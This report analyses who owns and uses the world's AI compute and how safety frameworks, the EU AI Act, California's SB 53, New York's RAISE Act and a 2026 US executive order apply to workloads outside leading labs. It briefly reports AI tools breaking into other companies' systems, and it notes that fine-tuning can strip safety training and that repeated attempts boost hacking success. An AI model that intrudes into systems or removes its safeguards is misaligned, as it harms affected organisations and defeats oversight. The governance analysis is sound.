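# Safety oversight of the AI compute that leading labs do not control

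## Who uses the world's AI compute, and who could oversee it

AI models run on specialised chips, most of them in large data centres. *Compute* is the capacity of those chips to do the arithmetic the models require. Developers use it for *training*, in which they adjust a model's internal parameters, or *weights*, by passing large amounts of data through the model. They also use it for research, including the many experiments behind every released model. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce an output, such as a chat answer, a block of code, a picture or the next video in a feed.

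The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses, and some laws use this total as the threshold for their duties. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that produces most of the public estimates in this area, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 2×10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform as many operations as the Grok 4 run, and 100,000 of them would need about a month.

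The H100 is also the unit for comparing whole fleets of chips. Epoch AI (2026) calculates a fleet's size in H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak eight-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is rough because the useful work a chip does depends on more than its peak speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6× over that year, while its compute in H100e grew 2.6×.

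Oversight also depends on whether a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. If it publishes them, the model is an *open-weight model*, and anyone can download, run and alter it. People usually alter a model by *fine-tuning*, which is further training that uses a small fraction of the original compute. The resulting model is called a *derivative*. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in capability.

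### Owning, renting, running and setting the rules

A single answer to "whose compute is it?" can mislead, because different organisations may own the chips, rent them, run a model on them, and set the rules for the model's use. For example, SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, but Anthropic has rented all of it since May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic runs its own models there under its own rules. Any promises that SpaceX's AI lab, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), makes about its Grok models do not apply to what Anthropic does there.

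Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had roughly a quarter, most of it in chips of its own design. Having so few owners could make regulation easier, but they use their chips in very different ways. They rent them out, give them to their own AI labs, or use them in products such as search and advertising, and Epoch AI cannot tell which of those uses is the largest. Some rented compute also passes through more than one company. Microsoft, for example, takes capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers.

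The *leading labs* are the five developers with the most compute in 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 shows that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year and had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent lab that owned most of its compute.

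Anthropic now wants to depend less on the big cloud companies that rent it compute and also compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under a plan named Anthropic Direct, the company will lease data centres that outside partners provide and manage. The big cloud companies will have no role in that part of Anthropic's compute, so there will be one fewer party that might notice a safety problem.

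The rules come in two main kinds. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. An *acceptable use policy* is the set of contract terms that bar customers from certain uses of a service or model. Acceptable use policies cover only the compute that serves customers, which can be the smaller part of a developer's total. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving Claude's users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025.

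### The leading labs' share

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives a median estimate for each of the five labs at the end of 2025, along with a range that Epoch thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power |
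| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip fleet and an estimated split within Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo to investors that credits Anthropic with 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip fleet and a rough split with its recommendation systems |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known capacity of its two Memphis data centres |

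The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. (Epoch's documentation gives 635,000 for SpaceXAI, which doesn't affect the argument.) The share of the world's AI compute this represents depends on the world total, which is less certain than one might expect.

Epoch counts chips from sales, and by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e, but some of these were not yet in operation. Nvidia and its rivals book the revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the chips must then reach a data centre and be installed. CoreWeave said installation took about three months in May 2025 and happened "within weeks" by the end of the year. Technical problems can also delay a whole product generation, as when overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months in early 2025. Because these delays vary, Epoch AI's *Frontier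 labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses scenarios. If the average lag is one quarter, the chips in operation at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If it is two quarters, about 12 million were in operation.

| World total | What it assumes | Leading labs' share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e | Every chip sold was running | 31% |
| 16 million H100e | One quarter from sale to operation | 38% |
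| 12 million H100e | Two quarters from sale to operation | 51% |

The 31% is the least realistic of these, since it compares the labs' working chips with a total that includes chips still in warehouses. The 51% is too high because it assumes a two-quarter deployment lag for the world, while Epoch's figures for Google DeepMind and Meta include a lag of only about one quarter. For DeepMind, Epoch starts from the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned, takes 69% of that as operational, and assigns 46% of the operational chips to DeepMind, which gives 1.58 million. The two-quarter lag should apply to Google and Meta as well. Using the low end of Epoch's operational shares (55% for Google, 62% for Meta) in the same formulas gives the five labs roughly 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million. Epoch concluded in May that the five probably had less than half, and that conclusion holds even with the longer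 lag.

Adding the medians gives only an approximate total, because the median of a sum usually differs from the sum of the medians. DeepMind's range, for instance, extends almost a million above its median but less than 600,000 below it. When several estimates are skewed upward like this, the median of the total is a little above 6.1 million. Adding the low ends and the high ends, which gives 4.3 and 8.8 million, exaggerates the uncertainty, because the total would reach either figure only if all five estimates were off in the same direction. Some of them might be, since they share assumptions about Nvidia's mix of chips. The data support little more precision than "somewhere between a third and a half".

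The world total covers data-centre chips from Nvidia and AMD, Google's and Amazon's own designs, and Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI believes these make up the vast majority of dedicated AI compute. The total omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves and the graphics cards in people's homes, which can run smaller open-weight models.

### What the rest of the compute does

About 10 million of the world's 16 million H100e are outside the five labs. No full breakdown of this compute exists. Epoch names likely candidates but does not give their shares: second- and third-tier language-model developers, inference on open-weight models, and models for images, sound, biology, robotics and recommendation.

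Epoch's median estimates can be used to size a few parts of the remainder. Meta's recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see, took roughly half of Meta's working chips, or about 0.8 million H100e. The same arithmetic gives perhaps 0.7 million for Google's internal uses outside DeepMind. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of all the compute sold, or about 1 million. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, and it covers all Chinese companies, not just language-model labs. Together, these parts come to about 2.5 million, a quarter of the remainder. There is no public data on how the other three quarters are divided among the candidates.

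The location of AI compute is better documented than its use. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. American law could therefore apply to most of the chips that leading labs do not control, whoever uses them.

The calculation shows that the leading labs cannot apply their own safety policies to most of the world's AI compute, because most of it runs other people's models. Other rules, such as the terms that Google's cloud customers sign, still govern some of the remainder. The size of the remainder also does not measure danger. A recommendation system can fill hundreds of thousands of chips and be of no use to someone who wants to build a weapon, while a harmful fine-tune of an open-weight model may need very few.

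### Leading labs' models on other companies' platforms

It is unclear whether the chips that cloud companies use to run a lab's models should count as the lab's compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, so a bank, for example, can use Claude without opening an account at Anthropic. The lab made the model, but the cloud company runs it, and Epoch notes that the lab may have no operational control over those chips.

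Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and books all the revenue, so Epoch counts the chips as Anthropic's. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute behind Microsoft's sales of its models and booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch leaves those chips out. They may equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting them would add at most about 0.4 million H100e to the labs' total, or less than three percentage points of a world total of 16 million H100e.

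For Anthropic, later evidence suggests that Epoch's figure for this channel is too low. Epoch had inferred from reported fees that cloud platforms brought in roughly $1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, 20–25% of the total, and used about 10% of its compute. But *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a report by 龙 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relays Reuters' reading of the confidential prospectus, which put sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds at $2.16 billion, or 47% of revenue. Compute may not track revenue, because the platforms' customers may use the models differently from Anthropic's direct customers. If the channel's share of compute rises in proportion to its share of revenue, about a fifth of Anthropic's 2025 compute served customers who bought access through another company's cloud.

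This doesn't change the labs' share of world compute, because Epoch had already counted those chips, but it does change who could oversee them. Someone checking a use of Claude on Amazon's platform can ask both Anthropic, which made the model, and Amazon, which operates the service, though each may not see everything the other sees. OpenAI has an even looser tie to the use of its models on Microsoft's platform, because it has received no share of that revenue since a renegotiation in April 2026.

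### Whether the labs' share will rise

All these shares are for December 2025, and Epoch expects them to change. It argued in May that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and because newer chips do more per watt, its compute grew about fourfold a year. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. If the two companies held 20% of the world total and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, their share would grow by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five.

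Epoch calls this a naïve illustration, and such growth cannot last long. If the five labs started with a combined 38% share and grew at that pace, they would be using all the world's AI chips in a little over three years. Well before then, their growth would have to slow to the rate at which the industry builds chips and data centres. For the labs' compute to keep quadrupling after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure each year, from a base that Epoch expected to be near $1 trillion.

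Figures from the autumn of 2026 mostly support the view that Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares of world compute are growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch analysis by Josh You published on 18 November, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, growing 4× a year, and OpenAI's growth at 3× a year. World compute grew 2.6× over the past year on Li's figures, more slowly than Epoch's illustration assumes. If each company's compute grew only as fast as its spending, Anthropic's share would double in about 20 months and OpenAI's in almost five years. Both periods are probably too long, since a dollar buys more compute each year. The companies can fund this growth for now. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that their combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105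 billion in August.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He reasons that they will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that because new chips do three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation, half of the new chips will provide more compute than everything already installed. The forecast is hard to reconcile with the labs' reported plans. Patel expects the world to add 50 gigawatts in 2027, half of which is 25. Yet Anthropic's capacity is on course to grow from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and a little over 15 in 2028, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information. Epoch reported in May that OpenAI's internal forecast was for a total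 in the low double digits in 2027. Anthropic's growth also slows. Its power more than triples in 2026, nearly doubles in 2027 and rises by about 60% in 2028, so on these figures its share climbs steeply in 2026 and much more slowly afterwards.

If the leading labs' share of the world's compute rose, more of that compute would come under their safety frameworks, but the amount outside the labs would not shrink. For example, if the world's 16 million H100e grew 2.6× in a year and the five labs' share rose from 38% to 60%, the compute outside the labs would still rise from about 10 million to almost 17 million H100e.

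### The chain of parties around a workload

An *oversight measure* is any way for someone other than the user to see, limit or stop a use of AI. Several parties between a model and its user may be able to apply one.

| Party | What it does | When it drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and sets its licence or terms | Loses its hold on copies once the weights are public |
| Download site | Stores model weights and distributes them, as Hugging Face and Civitai do | When the developer keeps the weights private |
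| Cloud provider | Rents out chips on which the customer runs its own software | When whoever runs the model owns the chips |
| Inference platform | Runs models itself and sells access to their outputs | When the user or the application runs the model |
| Application | Builds a product, such as a tutoring or companion app, on top of a model | When the user works with the model directly |
| User | Supplies the request and receives the output | Never |

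One company often fills several of these roles. When someone chats with Claude in Anthropic's own app, Anthropic is the developer, the inference platform and the application provider, while a cloud provider such as Amazon supplies the computing hardware. Meta fills nearly all the roles for its recommendation systems. It builds the model, owns most of the chips, runs the feed and decides what the system is for. Users control almost nothing, so any outside check on these systems has to come from the law.

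Open-weight models add more organisations to the chain. A start-up might build a companion app on a fine-tuned Chinese model, which an inference platform runs on chips rented from a cloud provider. Six or seven organisations are then involved in a single conversation. The platform handles the text. The cloud provider may know little more than who pays for the chips, unless it must verify its customers' identities, as banks do under *know-your-customer* (KYC) rules. The original developer may not know that the app exists, and each organisation can reasonably assume that another is checking.

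Any of them may also refuse, but the start-up can then look for a less strict platform or cloud provider, or buy its own machines. This *displacement* limits every measure that depends on a single party. It is most extreme when a person downloads an image model to a home computer, because the developer and the download site can act only before the download, and afterwards only the user can.

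## Checking whether a law or a safety framework covers the workload

Most AI safety rules apply to the developer of a model, and mainly to developers whose models took a great deal of compute to train. To find out whether a rule covers a workload, one has to trace the model back to its developer, even if that developer plays no part in running it. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Who developed the model?
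2. How much compute went into training it?
3. How large is the developer?
4. Has anyone altered the model since, and with how much compute?
5. Where is the model on offer?

A model is easy to trace if it keeps its original name, but a derivative may have a new name and no mention of the model it was built from. Researchers have ways to infer a derivative's base model, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people can defeat these methods with some effort.

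Developers often don't disclose their training compute, but anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of its training text can estimate it. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Two are for making a prediction and four are for working out how to adjust the weights. The model in the worked example below uses 37 billion parameters per token and trains on 14 trillion tokens, so it needs about 6 × (37×10⁹) × (14×10¹²), or roughly 3×10²⁴ FLOP.

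The developer's size affects whether the law applies in California and New York, but not in the European Union. The EU's rules apply to models placed on the European market, wherever the developer is based.

| Rule | What triggers it | Developer's revenue | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, images or video | Any | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
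| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Any | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Any, with the main safety duties above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | Any | Voluntary |

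### What a safety framework promises

In a typical safety framework, the developer sets a threshold for each capability that worries it, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and promises stronger safeguards or a delay if a model crosses one. The developer applies many of these safeguards while it serves the model. It decides who gets access, watches for misuse and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

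None of those three is possible once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models. In November 2026 they reviewed a safety framework that Concordia had written with the Shanghai AI Lab, and marked the steps that assume the developer controls deployment.

| Stage | Closed model | After the weights are public |
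|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | The developer can spot patterns of abuse and trace them to an account | The developer cannot see who uses the model or for what |
| Setting thresholds | Filters and access limits absorb some of the risk | The same capability is riskier, so the threshold must be lower |
| Analysing risk | Tests can cover the model as customers will meet it | Tests must cover what an attacker could turn the weights into |
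| Deciding on release | A moderately risky model can go out under controls | The controls disappear, so the choice of release method matters more |
| Reducing risk | Customer checks, filters and monitoring | Measures built in before release, or applied by other companies |
| Governing | Committees and review boards inside the developer | Fine-tuners, hosts and applications need their own processes |

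The case for lower thresholds depends on how altered models spread. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. An ordinary user cannot retrain a large model to remove its safeguards, but can download one that a professional team has retrained and published. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. Ordinary testing, in which evaluators send prompts and read the answers, shows only the minimum that the model could do after such fine-tuning.

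They sort models into three zones. Developers can release the full weights of a green-zone model, provided the risk would stay acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. They suspend the release of red-zone models. The yellow zone differs most between closed and open-weight models. A closed developer handles moderate risk with customer checks, filters on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs, while an open-weight developer uses staged or restricted release instead. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, nobody can recall it, and the response is up to the companies that host and distribute it.

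This framework is useful for identifying what fails, but it is a weak basis for checking a developer's conduct. Its thresholds depend on a "holistic judgment" of the model's surroundings, its possible attackers, its capabilities and society's ability to cope, so two developers could test the same model and reach different decisions. It also covers only models near the frontier. It leaves out loss of control on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse. That choice is debatable, since a developer that releases a model openly gives up the ability to withdraw it if it misbehaves.

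How much of a developer's safety framework covers a workload depends on who runs the model. If the developer serves a closed model itself, the whole framework can apply. If another company runs the published weights, the user benefits only from what the developer did before release. Once someone has fine-tuned those weights, even the developer's test results may no longer describe the model in use.

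### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act calls the company responsible for a model its *provider*. According to the European Commission, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold is low, and The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met it and another 126 that might have.

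The basic duties concern documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. Safety duties apply only to models that pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of parameters and the size of its dataset. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

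A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance in some other way.

Publishing a model's weights can reduce the developer's basic duties but not its safety duties. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation rules, unless they pose systemic risk or the developer makes money from access, for example by charging for commercial use. A Chinese lab that publishes the weights of a 10²⁶ FLOP model and offers it in Europe therefore has the same safety duties as OpenAI. According to PPC Land, an upstream developer can avoid responsibility by explicitly excluding the EU market. The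 company that builds the model into a European product may then have to take on the provider's role.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, confirms that the AI Omnibus, the recent law that postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, did not change these powers. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

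The enforcement powers had been in force for only four months in December 2026. They will probably be hardest to use against a developer that puts model weights on the internet and has no office, customers or revenue in Europe. A fine on such a developer could be hard to collect, and copies of the weights would stay in circulation even if it were paid.

### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

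Suppose a start-up uses 10²¹ FLOP to fine-tune the open-weight 3×10²⁴ FLOP model from the earlier calculation for a companion app. That is enough to train it on about 4.5 billion more tokens. A server with eight H100s, running at a quarter of peak speed, would finish in about three days.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute:

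- A third of 3×10²⁴ is 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The start-up used 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of that.

The start-up is not a provider. To become one, it would have to run about 1,000 H100s for 23 days at the same efficiency. Very few fine-tunes approach that scale, and the Commission says it intended this. Even if the start-up became a provider, its duties would cover only the changes it made.

A start-up that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute uses a substitute threshold. Freshfields, also a law firm, gives this as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The second figure applies here and comes to about 3.3×10²² FLOP, still 33 times what the start-up used. Oddly, a company that uses 10²³ FLOP to modify this model is far below the threshold if it knows the original compute, but at about three times the threshold if it does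 not.

Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May describe the one-third rule as an indicative criterion for this. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Such a fine-tune could use far less than 10²¹ FLOP and still make the model much more useful to a criminal.

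The original developer's model is above 10²³ FLOP, so the EU's documentation and copyright rules apply, except where the open-source exemption removes them. The model is below the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and far below the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. Unless the Commission individually designates the model as posing systemic risk, none of these rules requires anyone in the chain to test the fine-tuned version for dangerous capabilities.

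Some EU rules do apply to the companion app. Since August 2026, certain AI systems have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI and mark the content they generate, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. These rules help users recognise a chatbot but do not require anyone to find out what it would help them do.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 is well above that threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But the definition of a developer is based on the compute that a company itself uses or intends to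 use, so a company that does a small fine-tune of someone else's frontier model does not appear to become a frontier developer.

Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

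SB 53 makes the previously voluntary promises in the largest developers' safety frameworks legally binding. Each developer still decides most of its framework's content, including the thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one. The law also applies when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment. But a framework that doesn't mention downstream copies creates no duty to monitor them.

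Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. From 1 January 2027, it will require large frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The main practical difference for a company that already complies with SB 53 is the shorter reporting deadline. The New York law will change little for companies whose models are too small for SB 53 to cover.

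Federal law could displace both state laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that in June 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress circulated a discussion draft that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. The Department of Justice has also intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, following an executive order that called for a national AI policy. The draft has no legal force, and the Colorado lawsuit does not suspend California's law, so developers have to plan for both state laws unless Congress passes an overriding statute or a court blocks them.

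### The June 2026 order and open-weight models

The federal government's own testing scheme works differently from the state laws. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 through *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order mainly about cybersecurity. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

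Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise that companies that don't take part could still be at a disadvantage for government contracts or for selection as trusted partners. Those incentives are much weaker for a developer that has no federal business and plans to release its model to everyone on the same day.

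The US administration finished the details of its voluntary AI safety testing framework in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Officials previewed the framework to AI companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

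Critics objected to both the exclusion and the secrecy. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, argued that the country still has no predictable process in law for evaluating frontier models. He wrote that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Nvidia and Meta, which both develop open models, reportedly attended, so this complaint applies mainly to smaller developers.

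There is also a safety argument against the exclusion. Testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can still fix a problem after release.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exclusion in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that users can turn one open release into thousands of variants, so a federal test of the original could be out of date within days and still leave people with a false impression of government approval. He expects mandatory tests to lead to licensing that large companies could afford and small American developers could not, which would benefit China. He also points out that the summer's break-ins involved closed models. Oktenli would rather test AI agents as they run, with their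 tools, permissions and network access.

He is right about variants, but that is more a reason to change the test than to drop it. An evaluator can fine-tune the model for hacking before release and measure the result, as Tse and colleagues recommend. This would estimate what many later variants could do, although better tools or new fine-tuning methods could still make variants more capable than the estimate. The argument about cost is stronger against a mandatory scheme than against this voluntary one, which small developers could decline. Testing agents where they run works only if the organisation running them cooperates, and a criminal with a downloaded model will not.

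The exclusion may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at the same August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. A week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that such models could be included once they reached frontier-level capability.

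If the government keeps the benchmark score fixed, open models, which lag the best closed models by about four months, will soon reach it. If it raises the score as the best closed models improve, open models could stay exempt indefinitely while becoming more dangerous each year. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which the government would do.

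Even a wider framework would do little about Chinese models, which make up much of the supply of open weights, because the scheme relies on voluntary cooperation between American officials and developers. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. American agencies could still download and test those models after release, but without the 30-day head start.

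### What training thresholds miss

The EU and the two states all use training compute to decide which developers have safety duties. A developer can measure it, or estimate it before training begins, and it used to be a fair guide to what a model could do. It is now a worse guide because users can get more capability from the same model by using more compute when they run it.

Repeated attempts are the simplest way to do this. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 2% of its attempts, each attempt is independent, and a program can check whether the attack works. The probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The model's legal status has not changed, because its training compute has not changed. Longer reasoning has a similar effect, as does putting the model into an agent with tools and memory.

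*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's threshold, the UK's emerging code and the 2023 US reporting rule, since revoked, imposed no obligations on inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to obtain frontier capabilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. SB 53's rule on counting later training limits some of these methods, at least for a developer that does all the work itself, but it does not cover inference.

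Ansari illustrates how large the gap could be with a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers once, but might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts or reason at length. These figures are not measurements, and the reduction in training compute will vary between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answer, as in much hacking and programming. They help less in tasks such as planning a biological experiment, where each check may take weeks in a laboratory.

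Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, considers compute thresholds short-sighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable. Others reply that a threshold is only a first filter. It identifies, at low cost and before release, the few models that deserve a closer look, and it spares hundreds of small developers the expense of safety evaluations. Capability tests and monitoring after release can then assess risk more precisely. Ansari agrees with this view and considers thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

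The reply is sound but incomplete, because a first filter needs some way to catch the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. SB 53 grants no comparable power over individual models, so a dangerous model below 10²⁶ FLOP stays outside its frontier rules until the legislature changes the definition. The June order avoids the problem by measuring hacking ability directly, which is closer to what critics of thresholds want. But its test is voluntary, covers only hacking and, on the terms officials described in August, leaves out the models that outsiders can most easily alter.

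Rules on inference would have to work through the companies that run models. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI use during inference and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. Their readiness depends on a cooperative company running the model and a user of low or medium skill. Fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model, but controls on the surrounding platform, such as account checks and usage limits, can survive.

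## Setting conditions before and when weights are released

A developer cannot recall published weights. It can fix a flaw only by posting a corrected version, and Tse and colleagues point out that this reaches only the people who choose to install it. An attacker will keep the old copy. People with the weights can also remove the safeguards that developers currently build into models. A developer that wants to limit misuse therefore has to act before publication, by choosing the training data, testing the model, deciding which users get access first and setting the licence terms.

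*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no common industry standard for deciding when to publish a model's weights. The EU's Code of Practice recommends the same core safety measures before release for open and closed models. For open models, it encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on telling downstream users about the risks.

### Filtering the training data

Leaving texts about a dangerous subject out of a model's training data should make it harder to turn the model into an expert on that subject later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts relevant to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. By the formula in the previous section, training each model took about 2.3×10²² FLOP, less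 than a quarter of the EU's lowest threshold.

Their filter has two stages. A program checks each document against a list of suspicious terms and passes any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then decides which of the rest to keep. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, 8–9% of the total.

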